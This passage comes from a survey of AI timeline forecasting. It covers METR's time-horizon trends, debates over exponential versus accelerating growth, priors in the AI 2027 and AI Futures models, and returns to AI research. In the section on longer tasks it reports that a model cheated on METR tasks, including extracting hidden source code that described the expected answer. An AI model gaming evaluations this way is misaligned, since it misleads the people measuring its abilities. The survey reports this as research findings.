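where α is the intercept and β the steepness. When the two slopes become equal, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. An AI system whose slope approaches the human one at a constant speed therefore has a hyperbolic horizon, without any acceleration in its abilities.

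The result also depends on weak human data. Based on their fitted curve, METR's testers would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If the true figure were 50%, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warns that the weights are sensitive to such choices.

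### The case for a 5% limit

Hilton argued against accelerating fits in 2025, when the trend over the previous year was clearly steeper than the trend over the previous five years. His limit of about 5% applies only to extrapolating the rate at which growth has been speeding up. He thinks it fairly likely that AI will eventually speed up its own development and make growth accelerate. He also accepts that near-term growth could be faster than in the past, and would put a wide error margin on the slope of an exponential.

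His main reason is that the recent speed-up has a temporary cause. The newest systems were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase the compute for this method very quickly because they started from a low level. Once it uses about as much compute as the rest of training, it can only grow as fast as the companies' total compute. Another new method might cause another jump, but the shape of the current jump is no evidence of how often new methods appear.

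The student's refit puts the break in early 2024, more than half a year before OpenAI released o1-preview. That timing is weak evidence against this explanation, because the broken line fits only slightly better than a straight one.

Hilton also gives a theoretical argument for exponential growth. Training a system on tasks twice as long should take about twice as much compute, because the system receives feedback half as often. If compute grows exponentially, so should the horizon.

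The AI Futures Project forecaster who replied to Hilton agreed with most of Hilton's points about the data, but defended acceleration with an argument about skills. Someone who can make steady progress on a project for a million years needs hardly any new skill to continue for ten million, whereas going from a one-hour task to a ten-hour task requires planning and error correction. Each tenfold increase should therefore be easier than the last. Hilton finds this unconvincing because the longer project also has to combine ten highly intricate million-year parts.

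Other commenters argued that if AI systems become better than humans at everything, their horizon should be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. METR (2026) considers this a good argument for eventual acceleration. Hilton replies that an infinite horizon requires perfect reliability. A system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and 69 in a row about half the time. The AI Futures forecaster conceded that this counts against a singularity, though he found it odd that an AI system at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks beyond some length.

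Even if the argument from the end point is right, it does not establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is, and a forecast for the next few years depends on both. Hilton's low weight is better supported for such a forecast, but one of his premises, that AI was contributing too little to AI research to affect the trend, has weakened. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI's contribution to research in its November 2026 study of Anthropic. A forecaster who accepts that finding has a reason, independent of the earlier curve's shape, to go above 5%.

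### The data window as a prior

A forecaster who fits a straight line only to recent data, to avoid choosing between curves, is in effect choosing a prior. *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original doubling time of 7 months with one of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year with the 7-month doubling time and more than 10 with the shorter one.

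Using only the recent window puts no limit on how much the growth rate changed when the window began, and using all the data rules out any change. A model can instead state how large a change is plausible. Suppose the older data give a growth rate g₁ with standard error s₁, the recent data give g₂ with standard error s₂, and the change between them has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The estimate of the current rate is then a weighted average, with weights

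1/s₂² for g₂, and 1/(s₁² + τ²) for g₁

The table uses the two doubling times above, with illustrative standard errors of 0.1 for the older growth rate and 0.35 for the recent one.

| Prior width τ for the change (log units a year) | Current doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one rate throughout) | 6.5 months | 46 times |
| 0.25 | 5.1 months | 130 times |
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 400 times |
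| 1 | 3.7 months | 850 times |
| Unlimited (recent data only) | 3.5 months | 1,250 times |

The three-year forecasts differ by a factor of 27, though all of them assume exponential growth from now on. A forecaster who picks the start of the window after seeing where the points begin to rise will overestimate the evidence for a break, because a short, noisy series often appears to bend somewhere.

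Hilton proposes matching the window to the forecast, using one year of data to forecast one year ahead and five years of data to forecast five. Taken literally, this rule makes the strong assumption that growth over the next five years will repeat the last five in reverse, so any past acceleration becomes a future slowdown. For example, if the doubling time was 3.5 months over the last year and 7 months over the last five, the horizon would grow 11-fold in the first year and 380-fold in five. Growth over years two to five would then be 35-fold, a doubling time of 9.3 months, which is slower than either trend. That fits Hilton's view that the speed-up was temporary, but the rule would be a poor one for someone who thinks the higher rate is permanent.

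Few tasks support the recent window. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a crucial part of METR's original chart depended on only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. Other data can also change the slope. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and then relates it to human time, obtains a doubling time of about six months. This is outside Moss's 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, so a posterior from one set of tasks understates the uncertainty about the general trend.

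### Longer tasks and newer models

Results from new systems do not yet distinguish exponential from accelerating growth, partly because these systems are harder to measure. METR (2026) found that its results became more sensitive to the choice of analysis as systems began to solve most of the suite. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts at cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, far too few to fit a curve of success against task length.

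Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially even with the longer tasks in METR's November update, but that AI systems do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The linear curve predicts continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, but calling the trend exponential does not rule out a moderate bend. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

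Evidence of acceleration depends on which systems the analyst includes. According to thezvi, the public models alone show a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The speed-up on Anthropic's own index is clear only with the company's unreleased models included. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd regards Mythos as a single data point that may reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. The unreleased models are therefore important evidence, but few outsiders can check them.

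Mathematics may provide a separate test. Hilton later asked whether horizons there had grown faster than exponentially. According to the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom he quoted, AI systems progressed in yearly steps from problems that take a mathematician five seconds to ones that take one minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes. At a tenfold increase each year, Brown expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems, in 2028 at the earliest, but he says it has already done so. Hilton would treat a careful confirmation of this trend as substantial evidence against his own argument.

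Such a study would have to account for selection, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and rarely the ones they fail to solve. A commenter pointed out that scores on Epoch AI's mathematics index have risen steadily, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton does not think this settles the question, because scores on such an index could rise steadily while the time humans need to solve the same problems rises faster than exponentially.

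Moss's dates suggest roughly when time horizons could distinguish exponential from accelerating growth. In November 2027, when the quadratic curve reaches one month, or 167 working hours, the linear curve is at about 33 hours. That fivefold gap is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval spanned a factor of 13. By the end of 2029 the curves are more than a hundredfold apart, so even estimates that imprecise could distinguish them, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

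## How do timeline models justify their priors on the speed and acceleration of progress?

Since task results alone don't settle how growth will continue, published timeline models justify their priors in four ways.

- Past rates, such as how fast spending on training or the time horizon has grown.
- A causal mechanism that ties growth to something that drives it, such as compute.
- Physical or economic limits, such as the share of world output that could go into one training run.
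- Expert judgement, usually the modellers' own or a poll of their colleagues.

Most models combine several of these justifications, and the most important numbers often come from judgement. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

### Past rates and limits in the Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model that forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model's "Direct Approach" estimates how much compute developers would need to train a system whose scientific writing human judges could hardly tell from an expert's. The rest of the model projects the compute available each year by multiplying spending on the largest training run, the number of calculations a dollar buys, and a factor for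 better algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which the available compute exceeds the requirement.

Spending on large-scale training runs grew by between 25.9% and 151.3% a year from 2015 to 2022. Epoch AI first chose an 80% interval of 34% to 91% for future growth, well inside that range. In October 2023 it switched to 146% to 246%, almost entirely above the range. Both intervals are based on past growth, but the older one uses only the largest training runs, while the newer one uses all significant runs, which Epoch AI later considered a sounder basis. At the midpoints of 63% and 196% a year, spending would grow 11-fold or 227-fold in five years. The appendix still lists the older prior, so anyone who rebuilds the model from it will get the slower growth.

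Spending can't outgrow the world economy, so Epoch AI also limits it to a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. With world output at $117 trillion, the model's figure for 2023, this is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, and the median is about $165 billion. If v is the spending that the growth rate implies and L is the limit, the model sets actual spending to

L·(1 − e^(−v/L))

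This stays within 5% of v while v is below a tenth of L, and then levels off at L. Starting from $61 million in 2023, v reaches the median limit around 2030 if spending grows by 196% a year and around 2040 at 63%, so the limit matters much sooner with the newer growth prior.

In July 2023, Epoch AI replaced a staff poll on the speed of algorithmic progress with a rate measured in computer vision, which it now puts at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775). Polls still supplied the estimates of how well that rate carries over to potentially transformative systems and how far algorithms can improve in total. The appendix gives a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude for the total improvement (80% interval 2.2 to 12). At 0.4 a year, progress would reach the bottom of that range in under six years and the top in about thirty, so how long the measured rate can last depends on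 the polled limit.

The compute requirement depends even more on judgement. Human judges need more text than an ideal statistical test would to recognise a machine's writing. Epoch AI's poll gave an estimate of 53 times as much, with a 70% probability that the factor is between about 10 and 290. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. *Now this is forecasting*, a discussion of the model, lists it among the inputs that significantly change the median date.

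### A rule that gives an infinite horizon in finite time

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The accompanying timelines model forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes. Its prior for the horizon's doubling time has a median of about 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

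The forecasters relied mainly on judgement for the shape of the curve. They gave about 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to a constant doubling time.

Let T be the first doubling time and d the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, here 0.9. The first n doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(n−1) = T·(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

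As n grows, d^n goes to zero and the total time approaches T/(1 − d), the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shortens. If the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months.

| Doublings completed | Growth of the horizon | Time at a constant six months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
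|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 30 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 120 months | 53 months |
| 30 | about a billion times | 180 months | 57 months |

This is the singularity curve from the discussion of flat priors on dates, with the singularity at T/(1 − d). The original AI 2027 model fixed d at 0.9 in every accelerating simulation, so its prior on the doubling time T was also a prior on the date of the singularity. An interval of 2.5 to 9 months for T puts the singularity after 25 to 90 months, or between mid-2027 and late 2032, ignoring any speedup from AI systems that help with research.

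### titotal's critique and the authors' response

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in June 2025 that this curve largely determined the forecast and had little support. The curve's end date, T/(1 − d), doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Another reader had lowered the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder to 2035 but left the most likely date in 2026.

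Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and the doubling time starts at its median estimate. If each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches that level in 37 months, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds reaches it in 45. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years.

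The 10% rule also makes disagreement about the threshold matter less to the forecast date. One of the model's two main forecasters thought that a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought it needed ten years. Under the rule, AI reaches the second threshold less than eight months after the first, compared with 28 months at a constant doubling time.

titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. One followed the shortening rule, with each doubling about 8% shorter than the last, and the other was an exponential with a mild upward bend. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

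Another objection concerned how much AI systems speed up AI research. When titotal ran the model's formula backwards, the result implied that research in 2025 was going about two thirds faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The forecasters replied that this mismatch came from a bug, and that fixing it moved the median date nine months later. After they addressed all the problems that titotal and another critic had found, and made a few changes of their own, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

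However, they kept the accelerating curve and said that 45% had been too little weight for it, citing the arguments about long-horizon skills and infinite horizons raised in Hilton's debate with the group. In response to the nanosecond example, they argued that the doubling time should depend on the systems' capability rather than the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at 15 minutes, running the rule backwards gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the horizon becomes infinite only after 163 years.

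This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it provides no evidence for 10%. The corrected curve fit past horizons better, though the forecasters had not tested it on them before publication and attributed the good fit largely to luck. titotal is therefore still right on the main point, that the data allow the curve but don't favour it over gentler ones, so its weight depends on the conceptual arguments.

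### The growth factor in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. In the new model, the ratio d is called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" and applies to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If the current doubling of the horizon requires x orders of magnitude more effective compute, the next requires d·x, and an infinite horizon requires x/(1 − d) in total when d is below 1. Every doubling requires the same increase if d is 1. The forecast dates also depend on how fast compute grows and how much AI systems speed up research.

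Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, uses a median of 0.92 for d. To test the formula, he drew on his own coding projects to estimate how hard the doublings would be at different horizon lengths, then checked what his estimates implied for d. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months. This suggested that the formula, which shortens every doubling by the same fraction, speeds progress up too much at short horizons. He kept it because he found no alternative that was as simple and fitted his estimates better. Past data helped rule out extreme values such as 0.7, which fitted METR's earlier horizons poorly. Lifland does not consider his intuitions strong evidence, but he thinks there is little else to base the estimate on.

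His median for the current doubling time also rose, from about 4.5 to 5.5 months. If effective compute kept growing at its current rate, the two changes together would delay an infinite horizon from 45 to 69 months after the start.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, finds that removing the acceleration, which leaves a purely exponential trend, delays the Automated Coder (a system that could replace a company's whole coding staff) by five years, to 2034. If he also adopts the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030. Given his other settings, the prior on speed therefore matters almost as much as the prior on acceleration.

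METR warns that d alone can move this date by about two decades. That is a larger effect, and the other settings probably explain much of the difference. Lifland's median estimate is that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 125 years, and under exponential growth each doubling of that requirement delays the forecast date by one doubling time.

A commenter on the model questioned whether the arguments for d below 1 should affect dates. Those arguments may show only that human time is a stretched scale, on which very capable systems get enormous or infinite horizons, and not that such systems will arrive sooner. Lifland answered that a very long horizon would still be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That is reasonable if the required horizon stays the same. But a forecaster who lowers d because the scale stretches at the top should also raise the required horizon, so the priors on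 d and the required horizon should not be independent.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, leaves out time horizons, so it needs no growth factor for them. Automation can still speed up research in Kwa's model, which has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. The model assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, and that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

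Each input has a triangular prior, which rises linearly to a peak, falls linearly, and is zero outside a stated range. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. For example, he estimates that raising automation from 50% to 73% of tasks takes a gain in efficiency of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. A colleague would have started the range at 8-fold. This input alone pushes the median date to 2036 only if the gain exceeds 37-fold. If the prior on the logarithm of the gain peaks in the middle of the range, only about 10% of draws are that high.

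These bounds allow few simulations in which progress is slow. Lifland said the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain than the model's forecast.

### Deriving horizon growth from compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relies on a causal mechanism. Its three-step derivation uses Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for experiment compute, and A for the algorithmic improvement factor.

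1. The horizon depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(AC) for some function F.
2. Algorithms improve according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ, where β and λ have the same roles as in Tadepalli's model. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate.
3. The horizon and total compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. A 1% increase in training compute must therefore have raised the horizon by a constant percentage, ε.

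If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, the growth rates satisfy

g_Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g_compute

If the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that of compute, halving compute's growth rate lengthens the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14. OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

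Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in compute but share algorithms, to test the constant ε. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But there were only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line levelled off slightly at the top. If the levelling off is real, slower compute growth would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

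A constant ε means that every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of effective compute. This is the AI Futures Model's formula with d = 1. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that d is above 1, whereas Lifland's median is 0.92. There isn't much data for either view, and the third step of the derivation assumes that past horizons grew exponentially, which METR's results don't establish.

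The second step also assumes that only compute improves algorithms, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems that do research. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and limit their forecast to the period before such feedback becomes dominant. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

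A modeller who accepts these assumptions can set a prior on future compute instead of on d. This helps because budgets, chip supply and construction plans provide evidence about future compute, whereas nobody can observe d in advance.

### How earlier priors compare with what happened

Forecasters have mostly checked their priors by comparing single values with later data, which is a weak test of whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow. The errors so far have been in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's later model of AI takeoff predicted AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With the new data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

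The AI 2027 model erred in the other direction, since 80% horizons grew more slowly than its median settings predicted. The December 2025 model predicts a superhuman coder roughly five years later than the accelerating version of the AI 2027 model, and the slower horizon growth accounts for about 0.6 years of that difference. Most of the difference came from changes to the model's structure, including two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. A well-calibrated prior on the doubling time would not have prevented that part of the error. Lifland had set his own median at 2030 instead of the model's 2028 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

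The Epoch AI model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, with a median arrival date of 2029. The absence of transformative AI in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast.

METR's figures allow a rough check of AI 2027's prior on speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in early 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 70 minutes when fitted with its own slope, or 96 minutes with the slope shared by all systems. These imply doubling times of 5.4 and 4.5 months, both near the middle of the prior's interval of 2.5 to 9 months. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have given a horizon of 95 minutes after one year, and the 10% rule would have given 115. METR changed its tasks and its curve fitting between the two measurements, so the comparison supports the prior on speed but can't distinguish a constant doubling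 time from the 10% rule.

### Checking a prior by what it predicts

A modeller can find some problems with a prior before new data arrive by converting it into predictions about quantities that people can picture. For example, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6. With a constant doubling time of T months, the horizon after m months is 12·2^(m/T) hours.

| Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After two years |
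|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 96 hours | 768 hours | 49,000 hours |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| 7 months | 22 hours | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 14 months | 16 hours | 22 hours | 39 hours |

A prior on the doubling time with an 80% interval of 2 to 14 months implies a 10% chance that, within two years, AI systems will complete half of the tasks that take a person about 25 years of full-time work. It also implies a 10% chance that their horizon will still be no more than a working week. The modeller has to ask whether both tails should have that much probability.

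Each tail of the prior needs a justification. A doubling time of 2 months is faster than METR found in any of its three windows, so it needs a cause such as automated research. A doubling time of 14 months could follow from a 7-month trend if compute growth halved, as in the derivation by Whitfill and colleagues. A modeller who gives each scenario less than a 10% chance could narrow the interval to 3 to 9 months. The predictions for two years ahead would then run from 76 to about 3,100 hours, a 40-fold range instead of a 1,250-fold one.

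The shape of the prior also matters outside the interval. A lognormal prior, which is a normal distribution for the logarithm of the doubling time, fits the interval of 2 to 14 months but gives a 1.4% chance of a doubling time below one month. A doubling time that short would produce a horizon of more than 100,000 working years within two years. Very short doubling times make the mean predicted horizon infinite, so the modeller should report percentiles and set a minimum plausible doubling time.

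The more complex method in the AI 2027 model had an even wider lognormal prior on doubling time for a later stage of the forecast, with an 80% interval of half a month to 18 months. If the horizon doubles every half month, it grows 4,096-fold in six months.

Priors on acceleration need the same check. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours, the first doubling takes 4 months, and each later doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, which the modeller draws uniformly between 0 and 20%. After two years, the horizon is 768 hours with no shortening, about 5,000 hours at 10%, and about 220,000 hours at 15%. Above 16.7%, it becomes infinite within the two years, so the prior assigns a probability of about one in six to an infinite horizon.

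The modeller should also check the two priors together, because their tails combine. If the first doubling takes 2 months and each later doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 20 months.

It will take time for new measurements to test the tails. After six months, doubling times of 2 and 14 months give horizons only six-fold apart, which is within METR's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. After a year, they are 35-fold apart.

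## How are ranges for the returns to AI research chosen, and how much do they decide?

In several timeline models, AI systems speed up AI research. Whether that speed-up can sustain itself depends largely on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Published central estimates of r fall on both sides of one, the threshold for a self-sustaining speed-up, so the range a modeller chooses for r can decide the forecast.

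### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed. Doubling software efficiency, A, then doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run, so research output is proportional to A. In the research equation that Tadepalli uses, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ·A^(−β), where R is research output. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to

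A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above one, growth speeds up as software improves. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.6 as an example.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter |
| 2 | 19% shorter |
| 3.6 | 26% shorter |

When returns to AI research are above one, software efficiency follows the same kind of curve that AI 2027's 10% rule gives for the time horizon, and both curves reach infinity in finite time. Below one, progress continues but slows down.

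Whether r is above or below one matters less in the short run. With r = 0.9, five doublings take 5.5 times as long as the first one, and with r = 1.1 they take 4.6 times as long. A forecaster interested in the next few years therefore also needs to know how far r is from one.

### How researchers estimated r

The simplest estimate of r is the ratio of growth rates that Tadepalli uses. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) also fits models that allow for random variation in progress, but these need more data. For computer chess, they had a time series of successive versions of the open-source engine Stockfish. They converted rating gains into compute savings, with about 99 rating points equivalent to halving the compute needed. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

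Most other areas of software lack such a series. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had only an average efficiency growth rate for each field, so they used Bayesian inference. They measured research input by counting published papers and chose "relatively uninformative priors" under which exponential growth is the typical outcome. They estimated returns of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

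Tom Davidson co-wrote two other estimates. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares efficiency doubling times with input growth in several fields and gives a range of 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate of 1.2 on computer vision, with a range of a factor of three either way. Tadepalli lists these estimates together.

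| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

The chess range is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error, while Ho and Whitfill report 90% credible intervals.

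The choice of input measure can move an estimate across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's staff and compute to measure research input for language models. Staff grew at 0.85 log units a year and compute at 1.3. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending. Efficiency grew at about 1.1 log units a year, so r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. This is half the estimate from paper counts.

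Both measures miss research that spills over from elsewhere. Paper counts for language models leave out ideas from computer vision, and OpenAI's figures leave out academic work. A broader measure would probably grow more slowly and give a higher r. Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem in chess, where a modeller could count only the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs.

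### A log-uniform prior on r

A modeller might turn the range of 0.4 to 3.6 into a log-uniform prior. For a range from a to b that contains one, the prior probability that r exceeds one is

ln b / ln(b/a)

| Range for r | Prior probability that r exceeds one |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 2 | 43% |
| 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% |
| 0.4 to 10 | 72% |

Before the modeller uses any data, raising the upper limit from 2 to 10 turns a prior that leans against self-sustaining acceleration into one that favours it, even though the change may look like an admission of greater uncertainty. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would rule out values below 1.

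The probability that a log-uniform prior puts on r being above one depends on how its limits are set, however wide they are. It is 50% for a range from 1/M to M, 67% from 1/M to M², and 33% from 1/M² to M, however large M is. As M grows, all three priors approach the same improper density, 1/r, so removing the limits leaves the probability that r exceeds one undefined rather than neutral.

Jaynes's argument for the scale-free prior does not apply here either, because r is a ratio of two elasticities and has the same value in every unit. But a log-uniform prior on r is also log-uniform on 1/r, which is convenient because some economists report 1/r, or β/λ. A uniform prior on r between 0.4 and 3.6 would put 81% of the probability on values of r above one, while a uniform prior on 1/r over the same range of r would put only about a third there.

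Erdil and colleagues recommend Cauchy or half-Cauchy priors for parameters without units when the modeller has little information. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of one is proper without a cut-off. It puts half its mass above one, including 17% above 3.6, and 24% below 0.4. The modeller must still choose the scale, and doubling it would put 70% of the mass above one. But the modeller can defend a scale of one as treating acceleration and slowdown as equally likely, whereas the ends of a log-uniform range seldom have such a clear meaning.

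Erdil and colleagues also warn against a "double update", which means using knowledge of the data to set a prior and then updating the prior on the same data. Anyone who takes 0.4 to 3.6 as a prior and updates it on computer vision data risks this mistake, because the range came from computer vision.

### If experiments need compute

AI researchers may also need compute to run experiments, and more efficient software may not reduce that need much. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that a model that counts only cognitive labour as a research input would then overstate the case for a singularity.

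Ho and Whitfill calculate the effect of fixed compute using a Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour can partly replace compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds, acceleration is self-sustaining only when r/3 exceeds one, and all their central estimates fall below one after this adjustment. The adjustment lowers the probability of self-sustaining acceleration from 58% to 8% under a log-uniform prior on r from 0.4 to 3.6. If labour cannot replace compute at all, fixed compute prevents self-sustaining acceleration whatever the value of r.

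The evidence on how easily labour can replace compute is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) fitted two versions of a production model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. It was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, which implies that labour and compute must grow together. A wide prior on r does not cover this uncertainty, because the uncertainty is about the equation in which r appears.

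### Tadepalli's six inputs

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency returns and capability returns must both exceed one. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back research. If only capability improves fast enough, AI systems can attempt more tasks, but the fixed hardware provides less computing power for each one.

He calculates both ratios from six inputs. The growth rates in the table are in log units a year.

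| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal | Four published estimates |
| Research input growth | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform | Staff numbers at AI companies |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal | METR's trend since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform | Estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker |
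| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform | Human times for METR's tasks |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform | Earlier economic models |

Some ranges are better grounded than others. The width of the range for horizon growth comes from METR's confidence interval. For research input, the top of the range counts experiment compute as well as staff, and Tadepalli sets the bottom equally far below the baseline on a logarithmic scale. The baseline for k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The bottom of its range comes from lowering that threshold to one hour, and the top comes from a METR study of open-source developers.

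Tadepalli found no direct estimate of σ. He takes the baseline and upper limit from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, and extends the range down to zero because of Whitfill and Wu's lower result. A log-uniform distribution would not work for σ because it cannot start at zero.

The shapes of these distributions change the results. The baseline inputs give capability returns of 3.45, but the median draw gives 2.01. Much of the gap comes from σ and k. The uniform distribution for σ, from 0 to 0.83, has a median of 0.42, below the baseline of 0.61, and the log-uniform distribution for k has a median of 0.99, below the baseline of 1.31. A modeller who trusted the baselines more could have chosen distributions that peak at those values.

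### Pooling four estimates of efficiency growth

The sources differ most on efficiency growth. The relevant quantity is how fast the compute needed to run an AI system at a given performance level falls, because this determines how many AI researchers the hardware can run. Only one of Tadepalli's four sources measures this, so he gives it half the weight and splits the other half equally among the other three.

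| What the source measures | Growth rate (log units a year) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
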